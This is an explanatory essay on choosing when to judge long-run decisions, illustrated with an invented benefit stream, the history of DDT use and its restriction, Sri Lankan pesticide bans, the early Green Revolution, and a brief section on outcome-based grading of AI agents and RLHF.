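# When to judge a long-run decision: how verdicts change over decades and how to choose the date

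## What it means to judge a decision at a date

Some decisions have effects for decades. When a government bans a pesticide or a plant breeder releases a new wheat, the benefits and harms rarely appear at the same time. People who judge early can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from people who judge late, even when both are right about the facts available to them. Opinion has reversed more than once in this way on the insecticide DDT and on the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. Historians and officials who evaluate public spending have long faced this problem. It now also concerns people who build AI systems, because when a system learns from the results of its decisions, someone has to choose the date at which to judge those results.

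A verdict is an overall judgement that a decision was better or worse than a stated alternative. The alternative needs stating because a decision has effects only relative to one. An article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an action's consequences as the things that happen if you take it rather than its alternatives. The counterfactual is what would have happened under the alternative. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it, for instance by following a comparison group that a programme did not reach.

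Choosing the alternative to compare a decision with is harder than it sounds. The OECD and Islamic Development Bank's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines the counterfactual as the situation without the intervention. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on assessing spending proposals, uses a similar benchmark, "business as usual", but warns that this does not mean doing nothing. Without a given programme, households, firms and public bodies would still have pursued their aims with the budgets they had, and some of the results its supporters credit to it would have happened anyway. If an official describes business as usual as worse than it would really be, almost any proposal will look good by comparison.

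Philosophers often set a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, for the classic utilitarians, an act is right only if its total good minus its total bad exceeds that of every other act open to the agent. A railway can be better than business as usual but worse than another railway that could have been built, so two people can disagree about it for years without noticing that they are comparing it with different alternatives.

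Once the alternative is fixed, the natural measure of a decision at a given date is its cumulative net effect, which is all the benefits minus all the harms up to that date, compared with that alternative.

### A decision with no disputed facts

In an invented example, a decision yields +10 a year in years 1 to 10, −4 a year in years 11 to 50, and +1 a year after that, compared with the alternative. The unit could be millions of dollars or thousands of years of healthy life. Everyone agrees on the unit and every number.

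| End of year | Effect in that year | Cumulative net effect | Verdict on the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | +100 | better than the alternative |
| 20 | −4 | +60 | better |
| 35 | −4 | 0 | level |
| 50 | −4 | −60 | worse |
| 80 | +1 | −30 | worse |
| 110 | +1 | 0 | level |
| 150 | +1 | +40 | better |

The decision gains a total of 100 in its first ten years. It then loses 4 a year, so the total falls to zero at year 35 and to −60 at year 50. After that it gains only 1 a year, so the total doesn't return to zero until year 110. The verdict changes twice, and the decision looks like a mistake for 75 of its first 110 years.

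The verdict in this story reversed even though nobody learned anything new, changed their values or made an error. So when an old triumph comes to be seen as a scandal, somebody may have been wrong, but the reversal doesn't prove it.

The running total can also have the opposite sign from the effects people currently see. A journalist who visits in year 30 finds that the decision has done harm every year for two decades, yet the total is +20. By year 60, a colleague finds a decade of steady benefit, although the total is −50. Both accurately report the current effects, which are what matter when deciding whether to continue. That is a new decision with its own counterfactual, and the 100 units gained in the first ten years are kept either way. A sum over a century also combines effects on different people. Someone born in year 11 gets none of the early benefit and lives with the harm until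 almost forty.

Changing the alternative changes every total in the table. Suppose a rival option had been worth 2 more every year than the original alternative. Against that rival, the decision yields +8 a year, then −6, then −1. Its total turns negative in year 24 and stays negative, so the verdict now changes sign once, although the decision and its effects are the same as before.

These sums give an effect in year 100 the same weight as an effect in year 1. Economists usually shrink later effects by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate. Doing so here would move the crossing points and could remove the second one.

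### The day of judging and the last day counted

The phrase "judging it at fifty years" conflates two dates that can differ. The evaluation date is when someone gives the verdict, and it determines which effects, knowledge and values go into that verdict. The horizon is the latest date whose effects the judge counts. It can fall after the evaluation date, as when a judge in year 10 forecasts effects through year 50, or before it, as when a judge in year 50 counts only the first ten years.

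| Evaluation date | Horizon | Total, if forecasts are right | How much is forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 10 | +100 | nothing |
| Year 10 | Year 50 | −60 | 40 years |
| Year 50 | Year 10 | +100 | nothing |
| Year 50 | Year 50 | −60 | nothing |
| Year 50 | Year 150 | +40 | 100 years |

If forecasts were perfect, the total effect of a decision would depend only on the horizon, the last year whose effects are counted. The evaluation date determines how much of that total is already on record and how much must be forecast. If a judge in year 10 and a judge in year 50 both count effects up to year 50 and still disagree, either the first judge forecast badly or they weigh the effects differently. Better data will not resolve a disagreement that arises because one of them stops counting at year 10.

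In year 50, it is sometimes right to count only a decision's first ten years, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a ten-year programme kept its promises. The auditor's answer becomes misleading when people treat it as a verdict on the programme as a whole.

Institutions often choose the horizon by rule. The UK government tells its analysts to count costs and benefits over 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings, and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. Applied to the invented stream before discounting, those defaults give −50 if the decision was to build a road, +20 if it was to refurbish a school, and +100 if it was to pass a regulation. Under the same guidance, the horizon should also cover a proposal's whole lifetime, and analysts can agree longer periods with the Treasury for proposals such as vaccination programmes and nuclear waste storage. The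 ten-year default is hard to reconcile with covering the whole lifetime of a regulation that stays in force for 50 years.

### What the decision-maker could have known

Ex ante and ex post are Latin terms for "beforehand" and "afterwards", and evaluators use them in two ways. In the OECD/IsDB glossary, they refer to when the analyst works. An ex-ante evaluation comes before a programme starts, and an ex-post evaluation comes after it ends, either directly or some time later. The verdicts of +100, −60 and +40 on the invented decision could therefore all come from ex-post evaluations, so readers can't infer the evaluation date from the label alone.

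The other usage, the one that matters for verdicts, concerns information. An ex ante judgement assesses a decision by what the decision-maker could have known at the time, while an ex post judgement assesses it by what happened afterwards. A historian can therefore make an ex ante judgement fifty years later by setting aside everything people have learned since. The two judgements can also be compared. *Learning from Ex-Ante Ex-Post Cost-Benefit Comparisons* (Boardman et al., 1994) uses the Coquihalla highway to argue for treating such comparisons as a separate class of cost-benefit analysis.

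The two judgements can be opposite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice meets a runaway teenager who wants to go home and buys the teenager a bus ticket. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Buying the ticket was a disaster ex post, though it was kind and sensible ex ante. Some utilitarians treat the ex post judgement as the moral one and say that Alice did wrong but deserves no blame, which most people will find strange.

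Judging people by what they could have known is stricter than judging them by what they knew. Bob, in the same article, feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten, and they fall ill. He did not foresee this, but he would have if he had been paying attention. An ex ante judgement therefore counts the illness against him, though it would not count it against a small child who had no idea that rotten meat makes people sick. Much of the work of judging a decision made forty years ago is finding out whether the people in charge were more like Alice or Bob.

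### The choice, the outcome and the policy

"Was that a good decision?" can be about the choice, the outcome, or the policy of choosing that way. A medical case shows the difference. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to their subjects a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with it.

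Suppose the man dies during surgery. The outcome is as bad as it could be, but the choice still looks sound. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to patients who survive surgery, his expected remaining life was 0.92 × 15, or 13.8 years, against 10 without the operation. If the policy is to operate on every patient like him, about 80 in a thousand would die from the surgery and the other 920 could expect less pain and more years, so one death is very little evidence about whether the policy is good.

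Baron and Hershey argue that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, but they accept that outcomes can be indirect evidence. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is reasonable initial evidence of a bad decision. Outcomes can also teach something about the odds in similar cases. A person who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up gradually learns what share of it is red, though the draws would teach nothing to someone who already knew. A single draw adds little, so learning the odds takes a run of similar decisions.

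Scientists face the same problem when they judge studies by their results. According to a 2026 article in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, a well-designed clinical trial can appear to fail because its sample was small, while a weaker analysis can appear to succeed by luck. Rewarding results alone will therefore lead to more weak analyses.

This is a problem for long-run decisions because there are so few of them. A surgeon's policy builds up a record within a few years, but a country bans a given pesticide perhaps once, and the effects take decades to arrive. Even when the outcome is clear, it is only one sample. We may then be quite sure whether the outcome was good and still not know whether the policy behind the decision was.

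The evaluation date also affects some of the three questions more than others. Suppose the people who made the invented decision could foresee its effects in the first ten years but no later ones. Then the choice was good, and it is still good in year 50, when the total is −60, while the verdict on the outcome changes as the effects come in. If they could have foreseen all fifty years, the choice is questionable, and its defenders have to explain why they stopped counting effects when they did.

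### Grading an AI by its results

Grading an AI system's decision by its outcome means letting the effects happen, in the world or in a simulation, measuring them at some date, and using the measurement as the system's score. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, the agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash on hand at the end. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the agent runs an online business for 365 days, and its score is its final assets divided by its starting stake. Outcomes can also be used for training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method that rewards a language model for its predictions only after the real events have resolved.

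The best-known contrast is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. In a game the reward can come from winning or losing, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but nobody can write down a scoring rule for a helpful or tactful answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how RLHF handles this in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside rewards for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. People mostly rate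 an answer straight after it is given. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, object that the value of advice often depends on what happens after the user acts on it.

RLHF usually sets the evaluation date within moments of the answer, so later consequences count only through the rater's forecast. Outcome grading uses a later date and replaces some of the forecast with measurement, but somebody still has to pick the date. In *CEO-Bench* the evaluation date and the horizon both fall on day 500, so money that an agent spends on advertising in the last week lowers its grade unless the new customers pay it back by then. An agent trained on the invented stream would be rewarded for the decision if the evaluation date were year 10 or year 150 and penalized if it were year 50, so the choice of date would determine whether the agent learned to repeat the decision or avoid it.

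## Following a verdict: DDT and other pesticide bans

People often treat the decision to use DDT and the decision to restrict it as a single decision. Armies, health services and farmers adopted it in the 1940s. The United States restricted it in 1972, and most other countries later did too. Someone can approve of both decisions, because the alternatives were different. A health officer in 1945 had much weaker tools against malaria and typhus without DDT, while an American cotton farmer in 1972 could buy another insecticide.

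### From the Nobel Prize to Silent Spring

Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but it was not until 1939 that the Swiss chemist Paul Hermann Müller discovered how well it killed insects. Allied forces used it in the Second World War to protect troops and civilians, and it helped them control a typhus epidemic in Italy and Germany in 1943–44. According to NPTN, a US pesticide information service, malaria then fell from 400,000 cases in 1946 to virtually none in 1950 as Italy and the United States used DDT to eradicate it. When Müller received the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1948, the prize committee had excellent evidence of DDT's benefits but could have had very little about slow harms, because large-scale use had begun only about five years earlier.

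The praise soon went further than the evidence. In 1952 the US Department of Agriculture called DDT one of the safest all-round insecticides and listed "safety to wildlife" among its merits, a judgement that the US Fish and Wildlife Service quotes with some embarrassment in *The Environmental Quality Program*. Yet scientists had warned about the hazards since the mid-1940s, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). By the mid-1950s robins were dying with tremors where crews had sprayed trees, after eating earthworms that had fed on the treated leaves.

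DDT's benefit and harm both came from how slowly it breaks down. A sprayed wall goes on killing mosquitoes for about six months, which made DDT ideal for the plan the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 1955 to eradicate malaria by spraying the inside walls of houses. In a field or a river, the same persistence lets DDT build up in animals' fat and pass from prey to predator.

American use of DDT peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds. Three years later the science writer Rachel Carson argued in *Silent Spring* that overuse of pesticides threatened wildlife, human health and the pesticides' own value against malaria. Four US government panels reported on pesticides between 1963 and 1969, and all four recommended phasing DDT out, according to EPA's history. *DDT, Health, and Environment*, a defence of the insecticide from the period, reports that in 1969 a regional WHO committee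 asked for its use to continue. The committee included representatives of eleven tropical countries with over 700 million people. The two groups judged at nearly the same date with much the same science available. Their verdicts don't contradict each other, because the Americans were mainly weighing crops against wildlife, while the tropical governments were weighing malaria control against all other concerns.

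### The examiner and the administrator

The new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over responsibility for pesticides in December 1970. It began cancelling DDT's remaining registrations, which were required for legal sale, but refused to stop sales immediately because it saw no imminent hazard. Manufacturers asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript.

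The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, sided mostly with the manufacturers. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) summarized his recommendation as withdrawing all the cancellations. Easter (2020), in *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT*, a blog post first published in 2007, gives more detail from the 173-page opinion itself. Sweeney ruled on six applications, upholding two cancellations, reversing three and letting a sixth applicant begin the process. He concluded that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people. He also found that it could injure fish and useful animals and that it concentrated in food chains, but he thought its value to agriculture was greater. Campaigners for DDT nevertheless often quote him as finding no harm to wildlife.

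William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, overruled him on June 14, 1972. The full text of his opinion is in the appendix to EPA's *DDT* (1975). He called DDT "an uncontrollable, durable chemical" and gave three reasons. First, captive birds fed DDE, the main breakdown product of DDT, laid eggs with thin shells, and wild eggs laid since the spread of DDT had thinner shells than old eggs in museums. Second, high doses caused tumours in mice, and most of the cancer specialists at the hearing regarded that as a warning for people. Third, he judged that cotton, by far the largest remaining use, didn't need DDT, because farmers could switch to chemicals called organophosphates.

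Much of the disagreement was about how much proof to require. Sweeney wanted evidence that the uses still under consideration were harming birds. Ruckelshaus replied that, because DDT travels and persists, nobody needed to trace the damage to a particular field. He also rejected the human studies that the manufacturers offered as reassurance, noting that cancer can take decades to appear and that researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, since almost everyone had been carrying some DDT. He added that the balance of risk and benefit changes with time, since the risk grows as a chemical builds up or as people detect the build-up.

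Ruckelshaus's order left public health and quarantine uses in place, along with a few minor crop uses, and did not restrict exports. He wrote that the hearings had never concerned other nations' health programmes. He also delayed the ban until the end of the year so that officials could train farmers to handle the substitutes, some of which were far more poisonous to the user than DDT. The industry sued to overturn the order, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued to extend it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in December 1973.

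Most of the decline in American DDT use came before the 1972 order. Use had fallen from its 1959 peak to about 13 million pounds in 1971, as insects became resistant, better products appeared, the public grew worried and officials imposed earlier restrictions. The order could therefore remove at most about a sixth of the peak amount, and some of that use would probably have ended without it. People who credit or blame the order for the whole decline overstate its effect.

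### A check after three years

In 1973 Congress took the unusual step of requesting a review of the DDT ban. The House Appropriations Committee told EPA to consider all the ban's costs and benefits, including the protection of the nation's food and fiber. EPA delivered the review in July 1975, two and a half years after the ban took effect.

The reviewers sensibly listed Ruckelshaus's findings, went back to the evidence he had used, searched for newer work and marked each finding as confirmed, denied or without new data. They examined nearly 500 new articles on fish and wildlife and denied none of his findings in that area. Laboratory researchers had also discovered a mechanism for the thin eggshells, in which DDE blocks an enzyme that moves calcium in the gland where the shell forms. The number of young ospreys fledged each year off Long Island, New York, had risen from 4 to 26 as residues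 declined.

Witnesses at the hearing had said the ban could cost cotton growers as much as about $54 million a year. EPA's reviewers later estimated the actual cost at $7.75 million, or 2.2 cents a year for each American consumer. Losses were heavier than average in the Southeast, where about 10,000 farms each paid over $600 more a year at a bad time for cotton growers. The estimate left out possible effects on yields, which EPA was still studying.

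Three years was too early to answer the cancer question. The reviewers reported that valid studies of DDT's effects on people were "still lacking". They also reviewed only the findings behind the ban, not how those findings were weighed to reach the decision, which is where Sweeney and Ruckelshaus had differed most. And the agency was assessing its own work, without review by other federal agencies. Still, the review was a useful early check because it showed which forecasts could already be judged.

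EPA could also respond to new evidence without abandoning the ban. It temporarily allowed DDT against the pea leaf weevil in 1973 and 1974, and against a forest moth in 1974, after concluding that no effective alternative was available. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 2.25 million pounds of DDT on cotton.

### Malaria came back in Sri Lanka

The most serious charge against restricting DDT concerns malaria, and Sri Lanka is the usual example. The country had begun spraying houses nationwide by 1947. Annual malaria cases fell from about two million in 1948 to 17 in 1963, according to *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, and only six of those 17 were caught on the island. Health workers had also flushed rivers to destroy mosquito larvae, so DDT doesn't deserve quite all the credit. Still, anyone judging the campaign in 1963 would have had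 good reason to call it a great success.

From 1964, the government disbanded many of its spray teams. Cases rose from 1965 into an epidemic in the late 1960s, with 537,700 registered in 1969. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* attributes the resurgence to complacency. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* adds shrinking budgets, poor surveillance, rainfall and the wish to stop spraying before mosquitoes became resistant. None of these causes is a ban on DDT, and the epidemic peaked three years before Ruckelshaus signed the US ban. Sri Lanka brought DDT back to fight the epidemic.

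Resistance then made the renewed DDT spraying less effective. According to *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria*, Sri Lanka's malaria service detected possible resistance in two mosquito species in 1969, and by 1974 all the island's malaria mosquitoes were resistant. The country replaced DDT with another insecticide, malathion, in 1975. Accounts differ on how badly the renewed spraying failed. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* describes DDT as ineffective by then, but case counts fell markedly after the epidemic and rose again only in 1975. How much resistance contributed to the epidemic is also unclear, because it was first detected after cases had surged. The evidence better supports the end of spraying as the cause of the epidemic and resistance as the reason DDT couldn't repeat its first success.

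Sri Lanka had further malaria epidemics into the 1990s, including one of 680,000 cases in 1987. WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016, four decades after it gave up DDT.

### KwaZulu-Natal dropped DDT and brought it back

The South African province of KwaZulu-Natal comes closer to a test, because it did stop using DDT and malaria did surge. The province had sprayed houses with DDT since 1946. In 1996 it switched to pyrethroids, a different class of insecticide, because residents disliked DDT (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012, *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*). Tests at the time showed that pyrethroids were just as effective. By 2000 the province had 41,786 malaria cases and 340 deaths.

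Researchers found that *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that earlier spraying had apparently wiped out locally, had returned and could survive pyrethroids. DDT still killed every one they tested. The province resumed using DDT in March 2000, and malaria cases fell to 9,473 in 2001 and 380 in 2010. On those figures alone, dropping DDT looks like a deadly mistake that the province fixed by bringing it back.

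But the malaria parasite was also becoming resistant to treatment. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) reports that the standard drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, cured only 11% of patients by 2000. In January 2001 the province replaced it with a combination that cured 97 of 98 patients in the study and made them less likely to infect mosquitoes. Teams had also started spraying houses across the border in southern Mozambique in October 2000. Malaria in the region peaks from January to May, so the first full season with DDT was also the first with the new drug and with spraying next door. Hospital admissions and deaths from malaria both fell by 89% in the following year at the clinics and hospitals studied, but the totals alone can't show how much each of the three measures contributed. *High levels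 of imported asymptomatic malaria but limited local transmission in KwaZulu-Natal* (Raman, Gast and colleagues, 2020) likewise attributes the epidemic to both resistant parasites and resistant mosquitoes.

DDT probably helped a lot, because it killed mosquitoes that the pyrethroids didn't. There is a much weaker case that the 1996 decision was a mistake given what officials knew at the time. They replaced a disliked chemical with one that worked as well in every test they had, and the replacement failed later.

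### Did the ban kill millions?

In 2008 the British magazine Prospect printed both sides of this dispute. John Quiggin and Tim Lambert argued that no ban had ever stopped the use of DDT against malaria, and that the eradication campaign failed mainly because overuse on farms had bred resistant mosquitoes. Roger Bate, who had co-founded the campaign group Africa Fighting Malaria, replied in *DDT works* (2008) that the number of people who died for lack of DDT is impossible to know "but it must be millions". Both articles also discuss at length whether tobacco money was behind the campaign for DDT, which Bate denied, but this has no bearing on how many people died.

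The word "ban" covers several measures. The American order of 1972 ended the use of DDT on crops in the United States but exempted disease control and exports. Britain prohibited DDT in 1986 under a European directive of 1978, long after malaria had ceased to be a problem there. The first worldwide measure was the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, agreed in 2001 and in force since 2004. It permits DDT for controlling disease-carrying insects where safe, effective and affordable alternatives are unavailable. So the 1972 ban did not take DDT away from tropical countries, as the simplest version of the charge claims. In an online "malaria clock", the activist Steven Milloy blamed the ban for every malaria death since 1972, which assumed that nobody would have died of malaria without it.

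Bate himself was more careful, and accepted that governments were right to end farm use of DDT. He objected to the pressure against it in the 1980s and 1990s, when aid agencies wouldn't buy DDT, the World Bank and the US government discouraged it, and WHO's governing assembly called in 1997 for less use of insecticides in public health. Quiggin and Lambert concede part of this, quoting a WHO official, Allan Schapira, who said donors had sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where the government wanted DDT and the evidence favoured it. American rules may also have had some influence abroad. USAID's *1975 Court Stipulation* (1975) required the US aid agency to set out which pesticides it would support in other countries, and one option listed was to hold foreign users to EPA's own cancellations.

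To show that outside pressure against DDT caused millions of deaths, someone would have to identify places where a government would have sprayed it but outsiders prevented it, where the local mosquitoes were still susceptible, and where the substitute worked worse, and then estimate the difference in deaths. Bate gives no such estimate. Sri Lanka doesn't fit, because it chose to stop spraying and its mosquitoes later became resistant to DDT. KwaZulu-Natal fits partly, but its 1996 decision came from local complaints, and 340 people died in its worst year, in a province with free treatment and fairly light transmission. Most malaria deaths occur in sub-Saharan Africa, but the eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s never reached most of the region, so there was no large DDT programme there for the 1972 order to end.

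The reply has weak points too. Quiggin and Lambert wrote that nobody had ever used the American exception for health emergencies, and Bate answered that officials had used it several times against plague-carrying fleas in Colorado, New Mexico and Nevada. Quiggin and Lambert also blamed resistance almost entirely on farming, although Sri Lanka used DDT heavily in both fields and houses. Easter extends their argument by suggesting that Ruckelshaus "may well have saved millions of lives", because less farm spraying meant less resistance. This claim has the same defect as Bate's number. American cotton fields don't breed the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Asia or Africa, so the claim depends on how much other countries cut their use of DDT on farms because of the American example, which nobody has measured.

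Most likely, the 1972 order itself had little effect on malaria, and later pressure from donors led to some deaths, though nobody has established how many.

### Birds recovered, and cancer studies arrived late

The benefits to birds began to show within three years, but full recovery took decades. The US Fish and Wildlife Service counted 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the lower 48 states in 1963 and estimated nearly 9,800 when it took the species off the list of threatened animals in 2007. The government had also protected nesting sites, prosecuted people who shot eagles and moved young birds into empty areas, so the ban wasn't the only cause. But the eggshell evidence makes it hard to doubt that DDT mattered. Shells thinned when DDT arrived and thickened as it declined, and no other chemical researchers had tested by 1975 thinned them as much.

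Evidence on breast cancer took longer and is much less settled. In the 1990s, researchers from the Nurses' Health Study, which follows American nurses for decades, compared about 240 women who had developed breast cancer with a similar number who hadn't. They used blood the women had given in 1989 and 1990, before diagnosis. Women with the most DDE in their blood had no higher risk than those with the least, so the fear about breast cancer looked unfounded at the time.

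But the nurses gave their blood in middle age or later, nearly two decades after the ban. Barbara Cohn and colleagues used blood that doctors in Oakland, California, had taken from pregnant women between 1959 and 1967, while DDT was in heavy use. In 2007 Cohn's group compared 129 of these women who developed breast cancer before the age of 50 with 129 who didn't. Among women born after 1931, who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use in 1945, those with high levels of DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of those with low levels. Among the older women, DDT levels were not associated with risk.

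A 2015 study by the same group followed 9,300 of the daughters for up to 54 years and compared 118 who had breast cancer by the age of 52 with 354 who didn't. Daughters whose mothers had the highest levels of one form of DDT during pregnancy had 3.7 times the odds of cancer of those whose mothers had the lowest, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 9.0. These are small numbers from a single group of families in one part of California, and the 2007 result depends on splitting the women by age. But the studies have the strength of measuring exposure when it happened. Together with the nurses' results, they suggest, but don't prove, that exposure early in life may be dangerous even if exposure in adulthood isn't.

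If the association is causal, it worsens the verdict on using DDT so freely in the 1940s and 1950s. It improves the verdict on the 1972 ban by less, because the ban could protect people only from later exposure and came too late for a girl who grew up with DDT in 1950. It also partly vindicates Ruckelshaus for not being reassured by short studies of adult volunteers and factory workers, since a study begun in 1972 could not have followed a newborn to the age of 52 before 2024.

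### DDT as a last resort

Use of DDT against disease rose to 6,170 tonnes in 2008 and then fell to 369 tonnes in 2023. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used it that year, according to *DDT* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025). Most of the decline happened in India, long the largest user and now the only remaining producer. India stopped making DDT for its own use in mid-2024 and planned to end domestic use in 2025, once its stocks ran out.

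WHO now regards DDT as a last resort. It has found that in some areas people's exposure from house spraying exceeds levels of potential concern, especially for unborn children, breastfed infants and spray workers. But mosquitoes' resistance to DDT was also a major reason countries stopped using it. Ethiopia, which sprayed 1,445 tonnes in 2008, switched in 2009 because its main malaria mosquito had become resistant. Health services also have more choice, because the number of active ingredients WHO has cleared for house spraying doubled from five in 2004 to ten in 2024. Most of the alternatives cost more, which is why South Africa still wants DDT for mud and unplastered walls.

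The Stockholm Convention requires governments to review regularly whether DDT is still needed. A country that wants to use DDT must join a public register and report every three years, and an expert group meets every two years to judge whether the need remains. Of the 21 countries that have joined since 2004, eight have withdrawn. The verdict that DDT is still necessary therefore lasts only until the next review, and it can differ between countries. A single worldwide verdict in 2004 would have been wrong for some countries, because mosquitoes in Ethiopia were becoming resistant to DDT while many in southern Africa remained susceptible.

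### Two Sri Lankan bans with very different clocks

The organophosphates that replaced DDT break down faster and do less lasting damage to wildlife, but some are extremely poisonous to people. Ruckelshaus knew this, which is why he allowed six months to train farmers. Such training couldn't prevent suicides in Sri Lanka, where most rural homes had pesticides. Many people who took them in a moment of crisis died when they might have survived a less toxic product. The country's suicide rate rose about eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 per 100,000 people.

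Sri Lanka banned methyl parathion, the main American substitute for DDT on cotton, in 1984. It banned the remaining pesticides in WHO's most toxic classes in 1995 and several others over the next sixteen years. An early check would have given a mixed result, because some farmers replaced the products banned in 1995 with endosulfan, which also caused deaths until the government banned it in 1998. But David Gunnell and colleagues reported in 2007 that the suicide rate had halved by 2005, with 19,769 fewer suicides in the decade after 1995 than in the decade before. Duleeka Knipe and colleagues estimated that about 93,000 lives were saved over twenty years.

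That larger figure depends on the assumption that the high rate of 1995 would have continued without the bans, and hospitals also became better at treating poisoning. But the fall was concentrated in poisonings, and Gunnell's group found that it didn't follow trends in unemployment, alcohol use or the civil war. Crop yields did not visibly drop after the bans, because farmers had other products that worked. Twenty years of records were enough to show that the bans saved many lives at little cost to farming.

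In the spring of 2021 the Sri Lankan government imposed a far broader ban, stopping imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides at once. It did so to move the country to organic farming and, critics said, to save foreign currency. Farmers had little organic fertiliser to use instead. Rice and tea growers protested, harvests fell, and the government lifted the ban in November, about seven months after announcing it.

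Seven months was long enough to judge the policy, even though its promised benefits, healthier soil and fewer illnesses from chemicals, would have taken many years and were never measured. The harm was already clear at harvest, the country was running out of money to import food, and the government could still pursue healthier soil more gradually. Waiting twenty years would have made sense only if the later gains depended on the early losses. By contrast, anyone who judged the ban on toxic pesticides when endosulfan deaths rose would have missed nearly all of its benefit. Both bans removed farm chemicals in the same country, but the sensible time to judge them differed because only the pesticide ban left farmers with workable substitutes.

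### The verdicts by date

| Date | Who judged | Decision | Verdict | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Nobel committee | Using DDT | Triumph | Wartime control of typhus and malaria; about five years of wide use |
| 1952 | US Department of Agriculture | Using DDT on farms | Among the safest insecticides | Low cost and good results; early warnings about wildlife |
| 1963–69 | Four US government panels | Using DDT in the United States | Phase it out | Build-up in food chains, harm to wildlife |
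| 1969 | Eleven tropical countries | Using DDT against malaria | Continue | Two decades of malaria control |
| April 1972 | Sweeney, hearing examiner | Restricting DDT in the United States | Mostly unjustified | Seven months of testimony |
| June 1972 | Ruckelshaus, head of EPA | Restricting DDT in the United States | Justified for nearly all crops | The same testimony, with a different standard of proof |
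| 1975 | EPA | The findings behind the 1972 order | Upheld | First bird recoveries, actual cotton costs; no adequate human cancer studies |
| 2000 | South African health authorities | Replacing DDT in house spraying | Reversed | Pyrethroid-resistant mosquitoes; failing drugs at the same time |
| 2001 | Governments at Stockholm | Using DDT worldwide | End it, except against disease | Worldwide residues; continuing need in some malarial countries |
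| 2008 | Bate | Restricting DDT for health use | Cost millions of lives | Reports of donor pressure; no estimate of deaths |
| 2008 | Quiggin and Lambert | Restricting DDT on farms | Right, and no bar to malaria control | Legal exemptions, the history of resistance |
| 2017 | Knipe and colleagues | Sri Lanka's bans on highly toxic pesticides | Success | Twenty years of suicide records |
| November 2021 | Sri Lankan government | Its own ban on agrochemical imports | Reversed | About seven months of shortages and farm losses |
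| 2025 | van den Berg and colleagues | Continuing to use DDT against malaria | A worldwide end is within reach | Use down 94% since 2008; more alternatives, mostly dearer |

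## Following a verdict: the Green Revolution

The debate over the Green Revolution is about the decision by American foundations, aid agencies and Asian governments in the 1950s and 1960s to breed high-yielding varieties of staple crops and spread them as fast as possible. No government ever banned the new wheat and rice, so there is no counterpart to the 1972 order against DDT. The decision looked like a triumph in 1970 but much more doubtful by 1990. Since then, researchers have found new harms and much better evidence of the benefits.

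### Famine fears and an early prize

In the early 1960s India was importing grain, and many Indians remembered the Bengal famine of 1943, in which two to four million people died. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s. American officials also feared that hungry peasants would turn to revolution. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) doubt it was a coincidence that the United States supported rice research while it was being drawn into a war in Indochina.

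The breeders' main achievement was to make the plants shorter. Traditional wheat and rice tend to topple when farmers use a lot of fertilizer. Semi-dwarf plants stay upright because their stalks are stiffer, and they put more of their energy into grain. Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat programme in Mexico, took semi-dwarf seeds to India in 1963, and farmers there began planting the new varieties in 1966. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its first high-yielding rice at about the same time.

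Farmers took up the seeds quickly. Brainerd and Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, report that the new varieties covered 4% of India's wheat land in 1966–67 and 30% two years later. Nitrogen fertilizer use rose by more than 80% over the same period. By 1978 India was exporting more wheat and rice than it imported.

Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, five years after India and Pakistan released the new wheats. Müller's prize for DDT was about as early, but most of the benefits of the new wheats were still to come. Gollin and colleagues estimate that ten years after a crop's first high-yielding variety came out, its yields were 9% higher relative to other crops, and after forty years they were 75% higher. Incomes in countries that depended on wheat, rice and maize began to pull ahead only around 1975. In 1970 the prize committee could see that farmers wanted the seeds,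 but it had to forecast the rest, and its forecast was good.

### What became of the critics' charges

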